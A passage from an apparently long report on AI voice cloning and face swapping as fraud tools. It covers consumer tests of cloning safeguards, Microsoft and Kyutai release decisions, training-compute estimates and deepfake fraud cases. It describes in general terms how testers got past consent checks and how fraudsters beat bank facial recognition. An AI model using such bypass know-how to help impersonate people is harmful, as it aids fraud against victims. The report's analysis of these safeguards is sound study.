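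ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording within days, Bloomberg reported. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It set a penalty of $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought (WBUR, 2024). It also promised to check its customers more carefully and to follow strict rules for authenticating caller ID.

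If the magician had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no account to suspend. But the actual suspension came after the calls had gone out, and the telephone trace would have led to Kramer regardless of which software made the recording. The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false number with intent to deceive, which would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

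### Consumer Reports' test of six products

A hosted service can do more good by stopping a clone before anyone hears it. The best-known test of whether services do this is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American consumer organization published in March 2025. Its researchers played a stranger who has found a recording of someone online. According to IT Brew (2025), they tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio with each of six products.

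| Product | Consent check | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | Cloned | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick a box | Cloned | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick a box | Cloned | Free |
| Lovo | Tick a box | Cloned | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | Cloned after researchers got around the check | $1 |
| Descript | Record a consent statement | Harder, but possible with a clone made elsewhere | Free |

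Consumer Reports concluded that the first four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. NBC Miami, which carried an NBC News story on the test, counted five products with easily bypassed safeguards because it also included Resemble AI.

The test was small and relied partly on what the companies said about themselves. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* reports that some of them did not reply. The test also could not measure how often customers clone people without permission. But the main result does not depend on a large sample, because a product that lets a researcher copy a colleague's voice after ticking a box will let a fraudster do the same.

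### What each safeguard can and cannot stop

The user ticks a box to promise that they have the right to clone the voice. This may remind an honest customer to ask for permission, and it gives the company a reason to close an account if the promise proves false, but it doesn't verify the promise.

Spoken consent is a stronger check. The service shows a statement, asks the speaker to read it aloud, and uses speech recognition to confirm that the words match. It then compares the voice with the sample to be cloned, using speaker embeddings like those in ZONOS3-Mini. To be reliable, the check also needs some evidence that a person is speaking live. A system that compares only the voices will accept an old recording of the right person saying something else.

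Even a service that checks the words and the voice may accept a clone made with a laxer tool. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024), an NPR report, describes a test of six tools by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Three of the tools, including Descript, required a specific spoken statement, and the researchers satisfied all three with voices they had cloned elsewhere. Callum Hood, the group's head of research, concluded that if some tools are vulnerable, all of them become more vulnerable. An open model could supply the same kind of audio, so how well a company's consent check works depends partly on software the company does not control.

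A service can keep a list of public figures whose voices it refuses to clone. The nonprofit's test showed how such a list can help. Four months after the robocall, ElevenLabs refused to clone the five American and British politicians in the test, including Biden, but it cloned the three from continental Europe. The other five tools cloned all eight politicians, so the researchers succeeded with 43 of the 48 combinations of tool and politician.

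By March 2025, ElevenLabs' list covered hundreds of public figures, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. A longer list would still do little for most fraud victims, because someone who pretends to be a grandson in jail needs the grandson's voice, and no company has a list that covers everyone's relatives.

If a voice service keeps logs, investigators can ask it which account made a clip used in a fraud. But they first have to identify the service, and then trace the account to a real person. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new users only for a name and an email address. A card payment would give investigators more information about the user, but most of the products in the Consumer Reports test made a clone for free.

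Classifiers can check the words a customer wants spoken, or the finished audio. A text classifier can block a script that demands gift cards or bail money. It would be less likely to catch Kramer's script, which contained no threat or request for money and would have been ordinary campaign material if Biden had recorded it. Many family scams also use only a few words in the cloned voice, such as a cry for help, before another caller takes over.

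Audio classifiers estimate whether a recording is synthetic, and some can suggest which company's software made it, as Pindrop's did. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) cites research as evidence that many detection methods are unreliable in real conditions. That research used 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians from outside the laboratory, nearly half of them fake. Detection also usually happens after someone has heard the clip, when a caller may already have the money.

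### A later audit of Speechify

Sixteen months after the Consumer Reports test, the Consumer Federation of America examined Speechify in more detail. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, asks state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against the company. The claims are an advocacy group's allegations, but the complaint describes the tests behind them.

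Speechify now asked users to read a script aloud as a consent check, and it kept the tick-box. The testers reported that it accepted a recording that did not match the script, and that users could upload a file instead. It also produced every scam script they entered without a warning, including a fake delivery fee, a boss who wants gift cards and a grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and recreated the New Hampshire message, two and a half years after the original.

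The group argues that the script makes matters worse in one respect, because a customer who sees it will reasonably think the company is verifying consent. It therefore considers it deceptive to present the check as protection. Consumer Reports had similarly warned in 2025 that products with minimal safeguards might violate existing consumer-protection law. Both arguments work without a new AI law or a compute threshold, but they require a company that sells a service and makes promises about it. Speechify is such a company, with a head office in Miami and paying subscribers.

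There is less recent information about the other five products. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), published in October, still relied on the results from March 2025, and some of the companies may have changed their checks since then. ElevenLabs already listed customer screening and a "voice CAPTCHA" among its safeguards at the time of the Consumer Reports test, but the researchers only had to tick a box to make their clone. A safeguard on a company's list may therefore not apply to every product it sells.

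### Whether people can hear the difference

Once a clone has been sent, the next defense is the listener's ability to detect it. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using clones from ElevenLabs. When people heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two voices to be the same person about 80% of the time. In another task, they heard single recordings and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified the AI voices about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

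*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) compared clones of particular people with human recordings and with AI voices that imitated nobody. Listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time, the real people 62% of the time, and the AI voices with no human original 41% of the time. Because the gap between clones and real people is small, suspicion alone is not much help, since a listener who distrusts voices will also doubt many genuine ones.

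Participants in an experiment know that some of the voices are fake and have nothing at stake, while the victim of a scam call hears a few seconds over a phone line and may be terrified. On the other hand, a mother knows her daughter's voice far better than a participant knows a stranger's. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, studies how voices persuade and finds that people lower their guard when a voice resembles one they know. If so, familiarity may make a good clone more convincing.

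### What the fraud statistics count

The most widely quoted figure for AI fraud comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 people filed 22,364 complaints that the FBI labeled "AI related," with losses of $893 million. Those complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

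The label means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. It covers chatbots, fake profiles and invented celebrity endorsements as well as cloned voices, and a complaint can count even if the person filing it only suspects that AI was used. AARP, an organization for older Americans, described the $893 million as losses from AI-related scams "including voice cloning," which is accurate but could easily mislead readers about how much of the money was lost to voice cloning.

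Investment scams accounted for $632 million, about 71% of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, criminals in these schemes often use AI to carry on thousands of varied conversations, and some also use fake celebrity videos and voices. Fraud against businesses through fake payment instructions made up another $30 million of the AI-related losses, from 135 complaints. Scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress cost victims just over $5 million. The FBI does not say that all of those calls used AI, but even if they did, they would account for only about 0.6% of the AI-related losses.

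The $5 million figure is likely too low, because many victims never report a scam and others may not know that a voice was synthetic. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad describes, estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than three times the FBI's total for all internet crime. Respondents said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. The survey can include scams that victims didn't report to the authorities, but the 12% figure still depends on victims recognizing that AI was used.

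The FTC's figures are less specific because they cover every kind of impostor scam, many of which need no cloned voice. The agency recorded $3.5 billion in losses to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Consumer Federation of America. The rise is consistent with cheaper voice cloning, but also with more text messages from scammers posing as banks. Callers were pretending to be grandchildren long before they could clone voices, and NBC found little research on how often they now use AI.

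The statistics show that impersonation is a very large problem and that victims increasingly connect AI with fraud, but they cannot show how much of the loss depends on voice cloning. Individual cases give better evidence that the method works. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how the managing director of a British energy company sent $240,000 to Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like the boss.

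### Why the tool is seldom known

In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail that seemed to come from Steve Moser of the sheriff's office. Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* that scammers had copied Moser's voice and used his picture. Similar calls about missed jury duty or arrest warrants reached people in Georgia and Pennsylvania the same week. Reports from those states mentioned callers who sometimes sounded like local officers, but not cloning.

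The Florida report names no software and no suspect. That is normal, because most victims have no recording, and a recording carries no label identifying the program that made it. Even when police have a voicemail, they may lack the time or equipment to analyze it. The New Hampshire case was unusual because the target was the president, thousands of people received the same message, a specialist company studied it, and the person who made it talked to a reporter. Florida law does not depend on finding the software, because impersonating a police officer is a felony there regardless of the method.

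None of the frauds described here has been traced to an open model, and only the New Hampshire recording has been traced to a hosted one. Hosted services are easier to identify, so this does not show that fraudsters prefer them. A company such as Pindrop can study the output of a few popular products, whereas anyone can alter an open model. Cole writes that scammers have used "commercially available" tools for years, but does not separate hosted tools from open ones.

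Convenience is a reason to expect hosted tools to be common. When a website will clone a voice for free after the user ticks a box, a fraudster gains little from installing a model. Open models are better for someone who wants to avoid logs, make thousands of clips or change their voice during a live call. Brookman said that overseas criminal groups were already using real-time voice and face swapping to defraud Americans, but did not say what kind of software they used.

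Better checks on hosted services could stop careless or unskilled fraudsters and push determined ones toward open models. Claburn reports that the researcher behind the Consumer Reports study acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates matters. With open models as good as ZONOS3-Mini, quality no longer deters fraudsters from switching, but nobody has measured how many would. If most fraudsters are opportunists, strict consent checks could prevent a good deal of harm even though open models are easy to download.

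### Defenses that work for any voice

The simplest defense is to hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs. In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help, and a man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. Del Mastro spent five hours following his orders and wired $5,400 to Mexico, Arshad reports. She then called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

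The caller in that case told Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. Scammers try to prevent the call that would expose them. Hyun recommends that families agree on a code word, which lets someone test the voice without ending the conversation. The code word works whether the voice comes from an impressionist, a hosted service or an open model, as long as the family remembers it under pressure and has never shared it online.

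Businesses can make the same kind of check routine. A company can require staff to confirm payment instructions through a number on file and get a second person's approval for large transfers. A bank can delay a first payment to a new account. These steps matter because senior staff can authorize far larger sums than most families have. Cole reports that in February 2026 scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, and a private bank transferred $108 million as a result. Banks also have reason to stop accepting a voice as a password. Sharma and colleagues describe research in which synthetic speech got past voice authentication on WeChat and Amazon Alexa.

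Fraud checks by banks work best before the money leaves the account. About 74% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI came from complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, and a victim who has sent cryptocurrency usually cannot ask a bank to reverse the transfer. A bank may still be able to question the payment used to buy the cryptocurrency.

Telephone rules apply at an earlier stage. On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices made with AI. The limits generally allow such calls when the recipient has agreed to them, although NBC described the ruling as a ban on AI-generated robocalls. The ruling removed an argument that a caller such as Kramer might have used. It is less likely to deter someone who is already committing fraud and expects to remain anonymous.

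Regulators can act against carriers more easily than against callers. Two days before the ruling, the FCC had ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and announced that other phone companies could refuse all of its traffic if it failed to act within 48 hours. That would have threatened Lingo's whole business, giving it a strong reason to look more closely at its customers. This approach works well against thousands of identical calls from one source, but less well against a fraudster who calls one grandmother from a prepaid phone. It is weaker still when the call goes through a messaging app and bypasses carriers' voice networks.

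## Withdrawing or withholding an open voice cloner: VibeVoice and Kyutai

The developer of an open voice cloner decides which files to publish and how long to leave them up, but it cannot check individual uses as a hosted service can. Microsoft withdrew part of its VibeVoice system eleven days after releasing it. Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory in Paris, at first held back the part of its model that copies voices. Six months later it published a smaller model that included that part.

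### What Microsoft removed and what it left

Microsoft released VibeVoice on August 25, 2025, as a research tool for making podcasts and other long recordings. It can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers and clones each voice from a sample. The first version, called 1.5B, is built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A version built on a 7-billion-parameter model followed the next day, according to the update log of vibevoice-community (2025), a group of users who maintain their own copy of the code.

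On September 5, Microsoft posted a notice on the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, saying that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The company gave no examples. The tool's terms prohibited cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, whether for ransom or satire, so the misuse could have been serious or fairly mild.

In the December 2025 version of its notice, preserved by the GitHub user ivanrdg (2025) in *VibeVoice*, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible." Microsoft could not meet that condition for copies people had already downloaded. By May 2026, it had changed the notice to say only that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

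Microsoft took down the 7B weights, the code that generates speech and the demonstration scripts. It left the 1.5B weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* still offered them in August 2026. Anyone could therefore still clone voices by combining those weights with someone else's copy of the code. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a collection of copies for use in the studio's software, describes the withdrawn 7B model's rhythm and consistency as only marginally better than the 1.5B model's.

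### The copies that survived

Users saved the code and the 7B weights on September 4. Sources differ on whether Microsoft began removing files that day or the next. The maintainers of the community version of the code soon added a way to fine-tune the model on a new language or a particular voice, which the original lacked.

Copies of the weights also multiplied. *VibeVoice-Large-Q8* (Sarracino, 2025) is a user's version of the 7B model, compressed to make it easier to run. Another conversion, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, produced 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds on a high-end gaming graphics card. In August 2026, eleven months after the withdrawal, a Hugging Face account named VibeVoice still offered the 7B model with instructions for cloning a voice.

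Microsoft had released the models under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. It could stop offering the files itself, but others already had permission to share them. In *VibeVoice*, LeeAeron, who had uploaded a copy, relied on that permission and invited any rights holder who disagreed to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. The copy came from ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, so removing the files from one host would not have made them unavailable.

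Microsoft's documentation also says the release is not "licensed" for impersonation without consent, which is hard to reconcile with the MIT License. Even if that restriction is valid, it covers how people use the model and would not make an uploaded copy unlawful. A host can still delete a lawful copy under its own rules, as the image-model site Civitai has done with models of real people.

The copies may not keep Microsoft's safeguards. Microsoft lists a spoken disclaimer in every recording, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. AEmotion Studio claims that all three are "baked into the released weights." That cannot be true of the log, because weights cannot log what a user does with them. A developer can train a watermark into a model, but Microsoft does not say it did. If separate code adds the watermark and the disclaimer, a user can delete that code.

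### Kyutai's two releases

Kyutai published its 1.6-billion-parameter speech model on July 3, 2025. The model imitates the voice in a ten-second sample, including its intonation and recording quality. A separate network turns the sample into a speaker embedding, as in ZONOS3-Mini. Kyutai did not release that network, saying it wanted to prevent abuse and ensure that people's voices would be "only cloned consensually."

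Users instead got a library of ready-made voices, some from existing speech datasets and others from volunteers. Kyutai reports in its description of the library that its donation project received 374 recordings between June 2025 and February 2026, of which 228 passed verification. The library also includes Charles de Gaulle's voice, taken from a 1940 broadcast, with a note about copyright but none about consent.

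Kyutai released Pocket TTS on January 13, 2026, this time with the cloning component included. The model has 100 million parameters, needs no graphics card, and generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air. *Meet Pocket TTS*, an article by Harvey (2026) in the trade publication eWeek, reported that five seconds of audio were enough to copy a voice.

Kyutai required users to log in, share contact details and accept a list of prohibited uses, including cloning without "explicit and lawful consent," before downloading the cloning weights from its *Pocket TTS* page on Hugging Face. It also published a version without cloning that anyone could download freely. These conditions still applied to the cloning weights in June 2026, when OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* offered a copy so that its users could avoid the conditions. Kyutai's license allows the weights to be redistributed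 with credit, so OpenEnsemble could do this openly. OpenEnsemble repeated the ban on cloning without consent but did not ask users to agree to it.

The conditions require a promise from the person downloading the model, much like the tick-box on a hosted service. Kyutai learns who downloaded the weights but not whose voices they clone, and nothing in a finished recording links it to a particular download. The introductory file for Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* shows how loosely the consent rule works in practice. It lists, among the projects using the model, an add-on that lets players of the game Hogwarts Legacy talk with characters who answer in their original voices, but it does not mention whether the actors agreed.

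Neither that file nor Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, which described both models in September 2026, explains why Kyutai changed its approach. Competition may have played a part, since withholding the component made Kyutai's model less useful while people who wanted to clone voices could use another. In Kyutai's own tests of July 2025, its model scored 77.1 for speaker similarity in English. Chatterbox, already free to download with cloning included, scored 70.3, and a third model, CSM, scored 82.5.

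In December 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model with preset voices, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact its team. According to a version of the *VibeVoice* model card, Microsoft removed the component that would let users create their own voice embeddings. Microsoft had essentially adopted Kyutai's July 2025 policy, about a month before Kyutai dropped it.

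### Why withholding one component gives limited protection

A component that was never released is harder to replace than one that was withdrawn, because there is no earlier copy to pass on. AEmotion Studio and vibevoice-community both restored the withdrawn VibeVoice code, but neither offered cloning for the Realtime model. AEmotion Studio describes its 25 preset voices as the complete set because Microsoft never published the component needed to make more.

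Still, the published model can produce a wide range of voices, and the withheld network only selects which one it uses. Someone with enough skill could train a replacement for that network or fine-tune the published model on recordings of one person. Either takes far less work than building a voice cloner from scratch. The protection therefore depends on how much effort people are willing to make, and it weakens as methods and tools improve.

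For most users, switching models is easier than adding cloning to one that lacks it. The maintainers of vibevoice-community had little reason to add it to the Realtime model because they already had two larger versions that could clone voices. It is therefore hard to tell whether withholding the component stopped anyone or whether nobody tried very hard to replace it.

Some developers don't want the cloning ability. The maker of *Pocket TTS 100M ONNX INT8*, a version for voice assistants on small devices, deliberately used Kyutai's release without cloning and built in a single preset voice. Voice assistants and audiobook readers need to sound good, but they rarely need to copy a particular person's voice. These developers therefore lose little by using a separate version without cloning, and publishing one reduces the number of programs that come with cloning built in.

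### VALL-E 2 and the length of the delay

Microsoft had earlier withheld a model completely. In July 2024 it described VALL-E 2, which could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, but kept it for research because people could use it to impersonate someone or fool voice identification. Press reports collected in the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) described its output as equal to human speech.

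Full withholding leaves no weights for outsiders to copy or modify, but it does not stop other developers from building something similar. In February 2025, seven months later, Zyphra released two voice cloners with 1.6 billion parameters each, under a license that allows free reuse. Zyphra's *Beta Release of Zonos-v0.1* says that the models' quality matched or exceeded that of leading commercial products. Its *Zonos-v0.1* (2025) collection also includes the speaker-embedding component as a separate download.

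Seven months is only a rough estimate of the delay, because Zyphra was judging its own product and outsiders cannot run VALL-E 2 to compare them. A more cautious estimate is thirteen months, the time between Microsoft's announcement of VALL-E 2 and its publication of VibeVoice, which included cloning. VibeVoice may not copy voices as well as VALL-E 2, but the people who used it in unintended ways evidently found it good enough.

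A delay of seven to thirteen months is valuable if others use the time, for example if a bank stops accepting voices as passwords. The delay would have been shorter if all the laboratories that could build such a model had already been working on one, and longer if they had all agreed to wait. One company's restraint has little effect when a competent model costs so little to train.

### Does friction deter misuse?

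The case for withdrawing or restricting a model is that most people take whatever is easiest to get. A prankster who finds a dead link or a registration form may give up. In a Hacker News discussion started by pain_perdu (2026), *Pocket TTS*, one user complained about having to create an account, connect it to the command line and give contact details before trying the cloning feature. Another had not compared its cloning with a rival's because the feature was "walled." These are only two comments, from people who showed no sign of wanting to misuse the model, but they show that small obstacles put some people off.

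The argument against these restrictions is that anyone who downloads one surviving copy can make thousands of clips, share the model with others, or run it behind a website for people who couldn't install it themselves. The registration form may then inconvenience honest users while a fraud ring gets its copy elsewhere.

Download counts give some idea of how people respond, although they come from different months:

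| Files on Hugging Face | Clones from a recording? | Downloads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, VibeVoice-Realtime | No | 649,000 | July 2026 |
| Microsoft, VibeVoice 1.5B | Yes | 35,100 | July 2026 |
| Sarracino, compressed copy of the 7B | Yes | 2,712 | December 2025 |
| LeeAeron, copy of the 7B | Yes | 64 | May 2026 |
| Kyutai, Pocket TTS without cloning | No | 35,800 | April 2026 |
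| Kyutai, Pocket TTS behind the registration form | Yes | 32,600 | April 2026 |
| lunahr, Pocket TTS without the form | Yes | 6 | June 2026 |

The download figures for the three unofficial copies cover one month. Those for the developers' models come from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* and Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collections, which list no time period. Downloads may also outnumber users, since automated systems can fetch the same files many times.

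The official releases have far higher download counts than the copies in the table, which is consistent with most people using the developer's version. lunahr's copy of Pocket TTS had six downloads in a month (*Pocket TTS*), so few of the people put off by Kyutai's form can have turned to it. But OpenEnsemble's copy and several copies of the 7B model show no count, so the table understates the use of unofficial versions.

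The form clearly did not stop demand for cloning, because the version behind it had nearly as many downloads as Kyutai's version without cloning, which required no form. The comparison is imprecise, however, because OpenEnsemble's installation fetches some files from the version without cloning, so some of that version's downloads come from people who are about to clone voices.

Friction probably reduces casual use of a particular model. It is much less likely to reduce voice cloning overall, because people who meet an obstacle can switch to another open model or a hosted service where they only have to tick a box. Organized fraudsters have the most reason to look for a copy and need to find one only once.

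Better data could settle part of the dispute. Hugging Face and ModelScope could count the separate users who downloaded the 7B model, including every known copy, and those who downloaded competing voice cloners, each week before and after September 5, 2025. If downloads of the 7B fell sharply and the others did not rise, the withdrawal deterred people. If the others rose by about as much as the 7B fell, its users switched. For Pocket TTS, the useful data are how many people opened the form, how many completed it, and what the rest downloaded that week. A host could measure the form's effect more reliably by showing it to a random half of visitors.

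Even these figures would measure only how many people obtain a cloner, most of whom may be harmless. To learn whether making a cloner harder to obtain prevents fraud, investigators would also need to identify which model produced each recording in a large sample of fraudulent ones, and check whether a model appears less often after its developer restricts it.

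## Face swapping and live video impersonation

A face swapper replaces the face in a photo or video with another person's while keeping the original expression, head position and lighting. Free software for this has circulated since at least 2018, well before open voice cloners became good. An impersonator can use a swapped face to pose as a colleague in a video meeting or to pass the selfie check a bank requests before it opens an account. Many people trust both of these checks more than a phone call.

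### From one model per pair to one model for anyone

*DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that dominated face swapping at the time. It uses an encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a compact code, and decoders, which rebuild a picture from the code. The program trains one encoder on pictures of two people and a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder has to serve both decoders, its code comes to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as expression and head position, and each decoder learns to supply one person's looks. To make a swap, the program encodes a frame of the first person and gives the code to the second person's decoder, which draws the second person with the first person's expression.

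A model of this kind works only for the two people it was trained on, and *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) notes that each new pair requires retraining. The method also needs many pictures of both people, so an actor or a politician is an easier target than a private person with a few photos online.

In the newer design, the developer trains the system once for all users. A face-recognition network turns a single photo into an identity vector, much as a voice cloner turns a recording into a speaker embedding. In *MotionSwap* (Patil, Modi and colleagues, 2025), this vector has 512 numbers. A second network, the generator, uses the vector to redraw the face in a frame of video. The developer trains the generator on pictures of many people, so it also works on faces it has never processed.

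During training, a score called the identity loss measures how far the result is from the person in the photo:

L = 1 − cos(f(result), f(photo))

Here f is the face-recognition network, and cos measures how closely two identity vectors point in the same direction. When they match exactly, cos equals 1 and the loss is zero. This loss therefore trains the generator to produce faces that the network recognizes as the intended person. Other parts of the training penalize changes to the pose, expression or background, and results that look artificial.

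The best-known model of the newer kind is InSwapper, from the face-analysis project InsightFace. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 28.6 frames a second on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, with a delay of 0.05 seconds. That is fast enough for a live video call. *MobileFaceSwap* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2022), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a smaller model, with half a million parameters, that ran at 26 frames a second on a phone.

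### Estimating the training compute

Petrov and colleagues limited the training of their test models to about three hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017 that can perform about 11.3 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the training used:

10,800 seconds × (1.13 × 10^13) × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^16 FLOP

These small models produced faces only 96 pixels across. Running the same card for a week to get a better result would use about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

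Nobody outside InsightFace can make the same estimate for InSwapper, because its training procedure is undocumented. A good substitute is SimSwap, an open model that also works from one photo. Xu and colleagues report that SimSwap takes 55.7 billion operations to process a frame, and training takes about three times as many. Patil and colleagues trained their improved version for 400,000 steps of 16 images each:

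400,000 × 16 × 3 × (5.57 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP

This leaves out the attention layers that Patil and colleagues added and the network that scored how real the results looked. Their hardware and training time allow a rough check. They trained for about six days on an unstated number of Nvidia V100 chips. One V100, running at 40% of its peak of 15.7 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, would have performed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, and eight would have performed 2.6 × 10^19.

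More recent swappers often start from a large image or video model that someone else trained. Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*, adapted the image generator FLUX to make a swapper called ALADDIN. The main stage took about 4.5 hours on four H100s. At the upper end, *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025) reports that adapting a video model with 14 billion parameters to make LivingSwap, a system for film-quality video, took about 14 days on eight H200s. Two swappers based on diffusion, a method that builds a picture by removing noise in many steps, fall between these in compute. *DiffFace* (2022) reports ten days on eight A100s, and *Realistic and Efficient Face Swapping* (2024) reports 18 days of A100 time for REFace.

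| Training run | Basis of estimate | FLOP | Times below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaceLab test model | 3 GTX 1080 Ti-hours at 40% | 5 × 10^16 | 2,000,000 |
| SimSwap, improved version | Operations per frame × frames × 3 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 90,000 |
| ALADDIN, main stage | 18 H100-hours at 40% | 2.6 × 10^19 | 3,900 |
| REFace | 18 A100-days at 40% | 1.9 × 10^20 | 500 |
| DiffFace | 80 A100-days at 40% | 8.6 × 10^20 | 120 |
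| LivingSwap | 112 H200-days at 40% | 3.8 × 10^21 | 26 |

The figures cover only building the swapper, not training FLUX, the video model or the face-recognition networks, all of which the developers used ready-made.

A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover LivingSwap and none of the others, but LivingSwap is a poor choice for impersonating someone on a call because models of its type redraw whole frames many times. Luo and colleagues tested a similar model, DreamID-V, on the RTX 4090 and got 1.8 frames a second with a delay of 45 seconds. They adapted it into a streaming swapper that runs at about 21 frames a second, but the delay is still 1.8 seconds, long enough for the other person to notice. Developers have mostly used extra training compute to improve realism, but live impersonation requires speed, which the models trained with less compute already have.

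### What happened at Arup

The most famous video impersonation took place in January 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to fraudsters. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature from June 2024, gives the fullest official account but doesn't name the firm. The employee received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting them to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. In the meeting, the supposed officer gave instructions, then made an excuse to end the call and continued by instant message.

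A police superintendent told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake, and that the fraudsters had taken video and audio of the people they impersonated from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press (2024)). Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but made 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after checking with the head office. Arup confirmed to the magazine that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

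The police concluded that the fraudsters in the Arup case had recorded the video beforehand, although people often cite the case as an example of live face swapping. The video involved no interaction with the victim. The older design would have been good enough, since the fraudsters could spend as long as they liked on each face and senior executives tend to have plenty of footage online. The police have not said what software was used, so it is unclear whether the fraudsters relied on an open model or a hosted service.

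A second Hong Kong company lost nearly HK$4 million in May 2024 after an almost 30-minute video meeting with a fake financial officer. Police believe the fraudsters again played altered versions of public videos.

These cases were rare at the time. A legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong within a year. The police had kept separate figures since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. The Arup case accounted for about 98% of the money lost. The police may well have missed some cases, but a tenfold rise from a very small number can still be a small number of cases.

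### Scam centers and remote identity checks

United Nations agencies have since described live swapping as a tool of organized fraud. In April 2025, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) listed deepfake technology among the factors behind the growth of "crime as a service," in which criminals sell tools and services to each other (Blackburn (2025), *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns*). UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, also reports that scam syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools. UNODC's July 2026 report included real-time deepfake video among the tools that crime groups use (Fortune (2026)).

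Romance and investment scams are an obvious use of live face swapping, because a victim who has exchanged messages for weeks will eventually ask for a video call. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Dickson, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, described men who put on a digital "mask" to appear as beautiful women.

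Revenue from live swaps is much harder to estimate. UNODC estimates that scams cost up to $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (reported in Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). That figure covers all scams, including those that used only text messages.

The evidence is firmer for attacks on identity checks, because banks and lenders have records of each application. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a Hong Kong gang used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. Police arrested nine people and called it the city's first detected case of AI face swapping.

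*LCQ13*, the Hong Kong government's June 2026 reply to the legislature, describes a police operation that began in October 2025 against a group that used deepfakes to open bank accounts. The group took identity cards reported as lost, replaced the portraits using deepfake technology, and passed the banks' facial recognition to open 19 accounts. It then applied for loans and credit cards worth about HK$220,000. Police arrested 23 people, some of whom held accounts that had handled more than HK$190 million in criminal proceeds, though these were not necessarily the same 19 accounts. If accounts opened this way can move similar sums, weak identity checks may do more harm through money laundering than through loan fraud.

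The same reply describes the banks' existing measures as effective, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 accounts. The police do not break down identity theft by method, so there is no official figure for how often this happens.

### Whether people or software can spot a fake face

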